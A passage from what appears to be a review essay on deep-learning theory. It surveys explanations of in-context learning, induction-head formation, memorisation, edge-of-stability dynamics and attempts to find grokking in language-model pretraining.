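Neither rule specifies the computation inside the network. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proposes that attention layers carry out gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. This process adjusts temporary parameters represented in the activations, while the network's own parameters stay fixed.

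The equivalence is exact for linear attention, which leaves out softmax and weights each value by the raw match between its key and the query. Consider linear regression that starts from w = 0 and uses the loss ½ Σ (yᵢ − w · xᵢ)². One step of gradient descent gives

w = η Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ

where η is now a learning rate, and the prediction for a new input x is

w · x = Σᵢ (ηyᵢ)(xᵢ · x)

A linear attention head computes

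output = Σᵢ valueᵢ × (keyᵢ · query)

The two are identical if each key is xᵢ, each value is ηyᵢ and the query is x.

With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a new input of 3 and a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent gives w = 0.1 × (2 + 8) = 1 and predicts 3. In the attention head, the matches are 3 and 6 and the values are 0.2 and 0.4, so the output is also 0.6 + 2.4 = 3. The right answer is 6. A second layer can take another step using the remaining errors, 1 and 2, which raises w to 1.5 and the prediction to 4.5.

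When von Oswald and colleagues trained small linear transformers on regression, the learned weights matched the ones they had constructed, although individual matrices could differ if their product was the same. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) gives a reason to expect this by proving that one step of gradient descent is the best that a single layer of linear attention can do. According to *An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning* (2025), several layers can improve on plain gradient descent by correcting for the curvature of the loss.

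Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that these conditions differ from those of real language models. The experiments train networks explicitly to learn from prompts, whereas language models acquire the ability while learning to predict text. The hand-built weights also have properties that real models' weights lack. In the paper's tests on LLaMA-7B, in-context learning and gradient descent responded differently to the order of the examples, and the two behaved inconsistently on three measures of performance.

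Later work answers only part of this objection. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) extends the account to softmax attention, where the network may perform gradient descent with a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs. But its networks were also trained directly on in-context tasks. The gradient-descent account is therefore well supported for small regression models but has little support for language models.

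### When will induction heads form?

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) studies the training process. In its task, the network receives N pairs of items and labels, then one of the items again, and must output that item's label. All the items and labels are random vectors of length D, so the network cannot memorise them.

Muşat and colleagues' transformer has two attention layers with one head each and no MLPs. It concatenates each layer's output with the earlier vectors instead of adding it to them, and it has 28D² parameters, or about 115,000 when D = 64. They proved that the parameters stay within a 19-dimensional subspace throughout training, whatever the value of D. Their proof assumes that all parameters start at zero, that each step uses the average gradient over all possible data, and that rotating the items, labels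 or position vectors does not change their distribution. Because no direction in the data is special, the gradient cannot favour one, so each block of the weight matrices can only become a multiple of a fixed pattern.

In experiments, only three of the 19 dimensions ended up large, and together they form an induction head. Two of them set where the two attention layers attend, and the third sends the retrieved label to the output. Training only these three made the head form slightly faster than usual.

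For this three-parameter version, they proved that the formation time grows as N². Before the heads learn where to attend, they average over the whole prompt. The right label makes up only about 1/N of that average, so the output parameter takes time of order N to form. The other two parameters depend on a second signal that is also diluted by a factor of about N, so they take time of order N². The proof makes further assumptions, including continuous training, items and labels at right angles to each other, and a question that always concerns the last pair.

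In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) derived a slower growth, N/log N, for a different task. Their sequences come from ten-state Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one, and the induction head has to estimate how often each state follows another. Slight statistical biases in the data push the parameters towards this solution from the start. Gibson and colleagues removed one of these biases by redrawing the second-to-last state. As their theory predicted, attention to the previous state then grew with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it. The N/log N rule held for a simplified transformer trained with plain gradient descent, but more sophisticated optimisers and position encodings introduced effects outside the theory.

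In ordinary text the effect of context length goes the other way. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained language models with 50 to 350 million parameters on web text and added six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion. They fitted a formula for the number of parameter updates before induction heads begin to form:

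updates ≈ e^13.26 / (B^0.37 C^0.62)

B is the number of sequences in each update and C is the context length in tokens. Model size made no significant difference. For Pythia's settings, B = 1,024 and C = 2,048, the formula gives about 400 updates. Yin and Steinhardt found induction heads in these models later, at around step 1,000, but the formula predicts only when the heads start to form.

| Account | Effect of doubling the context length |
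|---|---|
| Muşat and colleagues | Training time 4 times as long, for long contexts |
| Gibson and colleagues | About 1.8 times as many updates, from 256 to 512 states |
| Aoyama and colleagues | About 35% fewer updates, but 30% more tokens |

The disagreement probably comes from differences between the tasks. In the item-label task, a longer prompt only adds distractors. Aoyama and colleagues, discussing a similar conflict, point out that a longer context in ordinary text also puts more tokens into each update and contains more repeated pairs. In language, these effects outweigh the one that the theories isolate.

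Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, but this overstates the formula's accuracy because both counts include the product BC, which the researchers chose and varied widely. When they fitted the formula to 80% of the models and predicted the number of updates for the rest, it explained 77% to 93% of the variance. That is still a useful forecast and requires only two settings known before training, but the formula does not explain why its exponents have the values they do.

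Aoyama and colleagues also refined the idea of bursty data by controlling how often a token repeats an earlier one in the same context, and how reliably the same token follows it the second time. With repeats at 10% of positions, induction heads formed if the next token matched at least 30% of the time. If it matched only 10% of the time, they never formed, however common the repeats. Repetition therefore matters only if copying gives the right answer often enough. A Zipf-like distribution made a difference only near the boundary between conditions where induction heads formed and conditions where they didn't.

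### Racing to memorise

The Markov chains also show how task diversity and fading are connected. Gibson and colleagues trained networks on K fixed chains. A network can use an induction head to estimate the transitions from the sequence, which also works for new chains, or it can recognise which of the K chains produced the sequence and recall the stored transitions. In the recognition circuit, the second attention layer averages over the sequence to form a vector that identifies the chain, and an MLP turns this vector into a prediction. When the researchers inserted the vector from another chain's sequence, the network's predictions followed that other chain.

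With fewer than about 94 chains, the network memorised them before an induction head could form. With more, memorising took longer and the induction head formed first. Gibson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing how fast each process ran. Slowing only the induction circuit's learning roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the MLP the identity of the current chain, which speeds up memorising, raised the threshold about tenfold.

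Above the first threshold, networks learned the general solution but later memorised the chains, because that gave a lower training loss. The general solution lasted longer as the number of chains, K, grew, and the trend suggests it would last forever beyond about 7,000 chains. A separate estimate, based on how many chains the network had memorised, put this limit near 5,000. The limit probably exists because the network can store and retrieve only so many chains. Both figures are extrapolations, since no experiment can show that a network will never memorise.

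Other explanations of fading differ in detail. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) describes one in which copying is more accurate for rare classes until the network has seen enough examples of each class to do better from memory. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found that their networks ended up combining stored labels with information from the prompt. This hybrid strategy replaced in-context learning but shared parts of its circuit, and in-context learning could not emerge quickly without it. Suppressing the hybrid strategy could therefore also delay in-context learning.

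### Different levels and real conflicts

The accounts forecast different things:

| Account | What it forecasts | Where it has worked |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian inference over training tasks | The answer to any prompt, given the tasks | Small networks trained on few tasks |
| Fit against complexity | Which rule the network follows and when it switches | Three artificial tasks |
| Gradient descent in attention | The answers and the weights that compute them | Small regression models |
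| Induction-head theories | How formation time grows with context length | Simplified two-layer transformers |
| Aoyama and colleagues' formula | The number of updates before induction heads start to form | Language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters |

The Bayesian and gradient-descent accounts can both be true of one network, because the Bayesian account describes the network's answer and the gradient-descent account describes how the network computes it. In regression with a single input number, one gradient step gives exactly the Bayesian (ridge) answer if the learning rate is η = 1/(Σxᵢ² + σ²), where σ² is the noise variance. Researchers then cannot distinguish the accounts by the network's behaviour alone and have to examine its weights.

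When a network has seen few tasks, gradient descent and a weighted average of the training tasks can give different answers. Gradient descent on squared error from w = 0 always gives predictions proportional to the labels, so doubling every y in the prompt doubles the answer. If the only training tasks were y = x and y = 2x, the weighted average could not respond this way, because its slope stays between 1 and 2. The networks that Raventós and colleagues trained on up to 64 tasks matched this averaging rule, so they were not running plain gradient descent from zero.

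In both the fit-complexity account and the racing account, memorising often wins in the end, but the accounts differ on what decides the outcome. When Gibson and colleagues slowed one circuit's learning, the threshold moved even though the loss and complexity of each rule stayed the same. The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues has no term for the speed of a particular circuit, so it could match this result only with new constants. The formula also treats the two rules as separate alternatives, which does not fit strategies that share parts.

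The two explanations may also make different predictions for very diverse data. Under the fit-complexity formula, a network eventually memorises as long as memorising still gives a lower training loss, although this can take extremely long. If capacity is the limit, memorising never gives a lower loss once there are too many tasks for the network. A larger network should then start to memorise at a number of tasks where a smaller one never does.

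## Do these explanations hold for models in practical use?

Most of the evidence for these mechanisms comes from small networks and artificial tasks, and it may not carry over to large language models. Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that grokking, double descent and a third puzzle, the lottery ticket hypothesis, rarely matter in such models. They call them edge cases, which challenge researchers' intuitions but do not feature prominently in practical deep learning. Researchers still study them intensively. By June 2025 the three papers that introduced them had 7,272 citations, and 149 papers at NeurIPS 2024, a leading conference, mentioned at least one of the three.

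### The case for irrelevance

Grokking mostly appears on small algorithmic datasets and becomes less extreme as the dataset grows. To produce it on other kinds of data, researchers have generally had to make the starting weights larger, as *Omnigrok* did with handwritten digits. When Jeffares and van der Schaar wrote their paper, attempts to find the standard form of grokking in realistic settings had failed.

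Double descent is also hard to find in published studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size, probably because regularisation and early stopping usually remove the peak in error. Error does rise at commonly used settings for reconstructed temperature maps and diffusion models, so this part of the argument is weaker for them.

The lottery ticket hypothesis, which Frankle and Carbin proposed in 2019, concerns pruning, the removal of weights from a network. It holds that any large, randomly initialised network contains a smaller one that can match its accuracy when trained alone, in no more steps. If engineers could find this "lottery ticket" at the start, they could train the small network and save most of the computation. But the original method has four steps:

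1. Train the full network.
2. Prune the weights that matter least.
3. Reset the remaining weights to their starting values.
4. Train the smaller network.

Finding the ticket therefore requires a full training run before the smaller network can be trained. Jeffares and van der Schaar think there is strong evidence that such tickets exist, but attempts to find them before training have made limited progress. It is also unclear how much time removing most of a network's weights would save on current hardware. Frankle said in 2023 that people should not be working on lottery tickets as a research area, although the original paper still held lessons about how to do science.

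In-context learning is part of ordinary use, since anyone who puts an example in a prompt relies on it. Its mechanism is in doubt, because induction heads seem to matter less for few-shot learning in large models than in small ones.

### By-products and objections

Jeffares and van der Schaar want this research to continue. They argue that its practical value has come mostly from by-products, which researchers should look for deliberately. Double descent led to a rule of thumb for setting a different learning rate in each layer, and to a measure of complexity that distinguishes training inputs from new ones. Grokking drew attention to rounding errors in softmax, which later work corrected. It also encouraged researchers to look for improvements that continue after ordinary test performance levels off, such as greater resistance to inputs designed to fool the network. Lottery tickets influenced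 methods for compressing models and for fine-tuning only a small share of their weights. Nobody knows how many of these results researchers would have found without studying these phenomena.

One objection is that some research needs no practical purpose because curiosity is enough. Jeffares and van der Schaar reply that few people in deep learning work from curiosity alone, and cite a survey in which 96% of machine-learning papers appealed to performance as a value. This doesn't settle what researchers ought to want. Another objection is that researchers already know that the value lies in broader lessons. Jeffares and van der Schaar reply that researchers' papers seldom show this, because they rarely compare rival explanations or test them beyond the original setting. They concede that this judgment is subjective, and note that funding bodies and researchers already have to guess which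 theories will be useful.

### A theory of training

Simon and colleagues are more optimistic about theory. They argue that a predictive science of training, which they call learning mechanics, is emerging. Their evidence includes models that researchers can solve exactly, limits such as infinite width, simple empirical laws, patterns that recur across very different networks, and theories of hyperparameters (the settings that engineers choose before training).

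The theory of hyperparameters has the clearest practical use. The best learning rate usually changes with a network's width, so tuning it for a large model is expensive. Theorists write the learning rate as

η = η₀ × width^c

and work out which exponent c, along with similar rules for the starting weights, allows a network to keep learning features as its width goes to infinity. With the right scaling, the best η₀ stays nearly constant as width grows. Engineers can then tune a small model and reuse the setting on a large one. The derivation assumes infinite width, and it does not fully explain why the method works so well at ordinary widths.

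Scaling laws are at least as useful but less well explained. A language model's test loss falls as a power of the computation, the data and the number of parameters, but this pattern still lacks a mechanistic explanation, and no theory can reliably predict the exponents in realistic settings.

Sceptics point out that decades of work have not produced a theory of deep learning. Simon and colleagues reply that networks worth explaining are fairly recent, experiments on them are quick, and other sciences also took decades. Sceptics also complain that solvable models are far simpler than language models, but Simon and colleagues answer that partial theories, such as the one for learning rates, already help. They expect their theory to break down in "many small-scale, handcrafted, or otherwise special cases". Grokking on modular arithmetic could well be one of these cases.

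Both papers call for theories that make predictions beyond the case that inspired them, so they disagree less than it may seem. A good test is the edge of stability, a puzzle about ordinary training that researchers first named, then explained with a mechanism, and now make numerical predictions about.

### Steps that should diverge

Suppose a network has one parameter x and the loss is ½Sx², where S is the curvature. Each step of gradient descent gives

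x ← x − ηSx = (1 − ηS)x

With a learning rate of η = 0.01 and a curvature of S = 190, each step multiplies x by −0.9. The parameter jumps from one side of the minimum to the other but gets closer each time. With a curvature of 210, the factor is −1.1, and after 50 steps x is 117 times as far from the minimum as at the start. The boundary between convergence and divergence is at S = 2/η, which is 200 here.

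A real network's loss curves by different amounts in different directions. The largest curvature, called the sharpness, is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. If the loss were quadratic, training would diverge whenever the sharpness exceeded 2/η, where η is the learning rate, so one would expect successful training to stay well below that value.

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained a small network on 5,000 images, using all of them to calculate every step. With η = 0.01, the sharpness rose steadily to 200, and the parameters began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, as in the quadratic example. The loss spiked about 215 steps later, but training did not diverge. The sharpness stayed at or just above 200, while the loss fluctuated in the short run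 and fell in the long run.

Changing the learning rate during training showed that it sets this level. In another run, Cohen and colleagues cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 after the sharpness had settled at 200. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped near the new limit of 300. They also tested momentum, in which each step carries over part of the previous one. In the standard version, where a share m is carried over, the boundary from the quadratic calculation is (2 + 2m)/η. The sharpness rose to that value and levelled off there too.

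Engineers could avoid the edge of stability with a smaller learning rate, but training would be much slower. In one comparison, training took 3,700 steps at a learning rate low enough to avoid it and 1,000 steps at a larger one. In a bigger image network trained with extremely small step sizes, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6, so avoiding the edge of stability throughout would have required a learning rate below 0.0009.

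### How the oscillations limit themselves

A small change to the quadratic example shows why training doesn't diverge. If the curvature S is a second parameter that gradient descent can adjust, the slope of ½Sx² with respect to S is x²/2, so each step lowers S by ηx²/2. Large swings in x therefore reduce the curvature that caused them. With η = 0.01, a step lowers S by only 0.005 when x = 1 but by 2 when x = 20.

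In a real network the sharpness is not a parameter, but it depends on the parameters, and Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, showed that the same thing happens. Let x be the displacement along the sharpest direction, and let y be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Approximately,

x ← −(1 + ηy)x

y ← y + η(α − βx²/2)

Here α measures how strongly ordinary training increases the sharpness, and β is the squared length of the gradient of the sharpness. The quadratic approximation leaves out the term βx²/2, which comes from the third derivatives of the loss.

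The equations produce a cycle. While x is small, the sharpness rises at a steady rate. Once it passes 2/η, y is positive and the swings grow exponentially. When x² exceeds 2α/β, the sharpness starts to fall, and after it drops below 2/η the swings shrink and the cycle can begin again. In the long run, gradient descent behaves almost as if it were minimising the loss with the sharpness capped at 2/η. That also explains the learning-rate experiment, because cutting the rate from 2/200 to 2/300 raised the cap from 200 to 300.

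The mechanism can be tested, since it would fail if growing oscillations did not reduce the sharpness. Damian and colleagues' analysis assumes that only one direction is unstable and that training keeps pushing the sharpness up, but it does not explain why training does this.

### Predicting the average path

Often several directions become unstable at once, and their swings interact chaotically. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) stopped trying to predict each swing and predicted the average path instead. For one unstable direction, they describe it as

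dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S)

where w is the average position of the parameters and σ² is the average squared size of the swings. The term with ∇S steers the path towards lower sharpness. Only one value of σ² keeps the sharpness fixed at 2/η, namely 2α/β, the same balance point as in the cycle.

The predicted σ² closely matched the measured oscillations in an image transformer. The predicted path stayed close to the real parameters, while a standard approximation that ignores the oscillations drifted away from them. The method also predicted the smoothed loss curves of several architectures, including when they were trained with RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. The loss falls steadily along the average path of gradient descent, even while the measured loss fluctuates. Like the progress measures for grokking, the loss along this path shows progress that isn't visible in the usual loss curve.

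These predictions are much more precise than any researchers have for the delay in grokking. But Cohen and colleagues derived the equations informally and took the constant sharpness from observation. Solving the equations also requires the network's gradients and curvature at every point on the path, so nobody can calculate the path without doing something like the training itself. It is also still unclear why sharpness rises. According to *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026), it rises only if the level at which it would settle is higher than its starting level and the learning rate leaves room for an increase.

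### The edge in language models

Engineers train language models on random batches of data, usually with adaptive methods such as AdamW. In such training, the sharpness does not settle neatly at 2/η, as researchers had already noted for random batches in the 2021 experiments. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore had to redefine the edge. At various points in training, they replaced the loss with its quadratic approximation and compared how the two behaved.

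The quadratic approximation failed in two ways. The loss curves downwards in some directions, and along these the approximation diverges at any learning rate, although real training stays stable. Cai and colleagues call this the edge of convexity and found it in every pretraining run. After removing its effect, they varied the learning rate in the approximation. In one example, it stayed stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the real learning rate but diverged at 1.2 times, so training there was close to the boundary of stability.

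This second pattern was common in models with up to 787 million parameters, but it disappeared when the learning rate became small, as it usually does late in training, or when the batches were too small. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* cites a report of similar behaviour in models with up to 7 billion parameters.

In that paper, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied Muon, a newer optimiser that changes the direction of each update as well as its size. On a one-parameter quadratic, three things happen together at the boundary: the loss stops changing from step to step, each update exactly reverses the last, and the parameter neither approaches the minimum nor moves away. With Muon, these did not all happen together in models with 130 million and 1 billion parameters. The loss reached its balance point while successive updates were far from reversing each other.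 A measure of sharpness adapted to Muon still levelled off, as in the original pattern.

The evidence that the edge of stability occurs in practical training is therefore stronger than the evidence for grokking or double descent. However, these studies mainly detect the boundary in language models. The equations for the feedback come from training on all the data at once, and they may be less accurate for training on random batches.

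### Looking for grokking in pretraining

A language model is trained on most of its text about once, so it doesn't fit a small training set perfectly and then keep training on it. Anyone looking for grokking in pretraining has to decide what counts as fitting the data and what counts as generalising.

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) studied ten saved versions of OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. They counted a piece of training text as memorised once the model's loss on it became low and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalisation, they trained each version further to follow instructions, then tested it on mathematics, code and two kinds of question answering. Test scores typically began to improve steadily only after the model had memorised enough text, and the delay was longer for mathematics and code.

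A study of OLMoE did not find grokking across the whole dataset, where the model would memorise most of the data together and solve most test questions together later. The study then paired groups of training texts with similar benchmark questions and found delays between memorising the texts and solving the matching questions, which it calls local grokking. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer sends a token to only a few of its subnetworks. After the loss on a text had settled, the routes of different texts through these subnetworks became more alike. This change tracked benchmark scores and may be a way to monitor training with little computation.

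The evidence for grokking itself is weaker. A model can have a low loss on a text before training on it, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work might call this generalisation. They also grouped benchmark questions by the step at which the answers became reliably correct, and this grouping partly produces the rise in accuracy around that step.

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, criticise the extra instruction training because it leaves unclear whether pretraining alone produced the delay, and they object that the earlier study had no validation set. Their test uses pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, and the model counts as right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. For each pair, they identified the key phrase, such as a subject and its verb. They put the pair in a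 substitute training set if either version of the phrase appeared word for word in the training text, and in a substitute validation set if neither did.

They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters for 2,000 steps. On five kinds of grammar, the 60-million-parameter models reached 80% accuracy on the substitute training set before reaching it on the validation set. To check whether the number of pairs in each set explained this delay, they compared it with the delays from 1,000 random splits of the same sizes.

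| | Original grokking | Li and colleagues | Muckatira and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure to the data | Many repetitions | About once | Little repetition |
| Sign of fitting | Near-perfect training accuracy | Low, stable loss on a text | 80% accuracy on pairs with a phrase in the training text |
| Sign of generalising | High accuracy on unseen equations | Better benchmark scores after extra training | 80% accuracy on the other pairs |

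The five kinds of grammar were not a random sample. Muckatira and colleagues excluded those that the models learned too early or never learned well, which left six, then dropped one that showed no delay. Phrases that occur in the training text probably also contain more common words, which random splits do not control for. Finally, a phrase counted as seen if it appeared anywhere in the 2,000 steps, even if the model passed 80% before reaching it.

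Both studies found that some abilities develop later than others and that internal changes accompany the delay. Neither establishes that this is the phenomenon seen in modular addition, where a network first stores answers and only much later replaces them with a rule. In pretraining, the overall loss never gets close to zero, so the model always has something to learn from new text. Explanations of grokking that rely on a nearly vanished training signal therefore do not transfer easily. Better evidence would come from testing an effect those explanations predict, such as ungrokking, in which a model that had learned a grammatical rule would lose it if training continued on a small enough set of examples.

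### From 12,000 to 50 million parameters

Another approach is to keep the toy task and enlarge the network. In *Small Enough to Know Everything*, Ootani (2026), an independent researcher, tested whether three regularities found in networks with 12,000 parameters also hold at 1 million and 50 million. Ootani preregistered the predictions and success criteria before collecting the results, a practice that Jeffares and van der Schaar recommend.

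All the tasks are tables of about 100 entries, such as addition modulo 10. They are small enough for a computer to calculate the best accuracy any learner could expect from a given training set. For example, if the training data leaves out every sum that begins with a particular number, a learner cannot tell from the data what that number's symbol means. With none, one, two or three numbers missing in this way, the best expected test accuracy is 100%, 71%, 43% and 14%, respectively.

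The second regularity concerned symbols that mean different things in different positions, such as a symbol that stands for 3 as the first number in a sum and 7 as the second. Ootani measured this conflict by the number of swaps needed to make the codes for the two positions agree, and predicted that more conflict would delay grokking. The third regularity was that a medium amount of weight decay works best.

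| Result (12 networks per setting, except for the correlation) | 12,000 parameters | 1 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks that grokked with 0, 1, 2 and 3 numbers missing | 12, 2, 1, 0 | 12, 3, 0, 0 | 12, 2, 0, 0 |
| Correlation between conflict and delay | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Networks that grokked with weight decay of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.3 | 10, 12, 12 | 8, 12, 12 | 1, 12, 12 |

None of the 144 runs significantly exceeded the ceiling on test accuracy. But the ceiling follows from what the training data contain, so a larger network could hardly have exceeded it. The order of the counts in the first row is not very surprising either, because a network counted as having grokked if its test accuracy reached 70%. That threshold is just below the ceiling when one number is missing and far above it when two or three are missing.

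The effect of conflicting symbols grew in larger networks. This result is more informative because the effect could easily have disappeared. With a conflict of four swaps, 7 of 12 networks grokked at 12,000 parameters, 2 at 1 million and none at 50 million. Lower learning rates and three times as much training barely helped the largest networks. Results from the small networks therefore predicted which tasks would be harder for larger networks, but not how much harder.

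The prediction about weight decay failed. The strongest setting worked as well as the medium one at every size, including 12,000 parameters, where the pattern was first seen. Ootani attributes this to the new networks being trained from scratch, which the earlier ones were not, and concludes that the pattern was specific to the old set-up.

The study enlarged the networks about 4,000-fold but kept the tasks tiny. It is evidence that some properties of a toy task still matter when a much larger network is trained on it. Testing whether they matter for language would require a different method, because nobody can list every possible sentence and calculate the ceiling.
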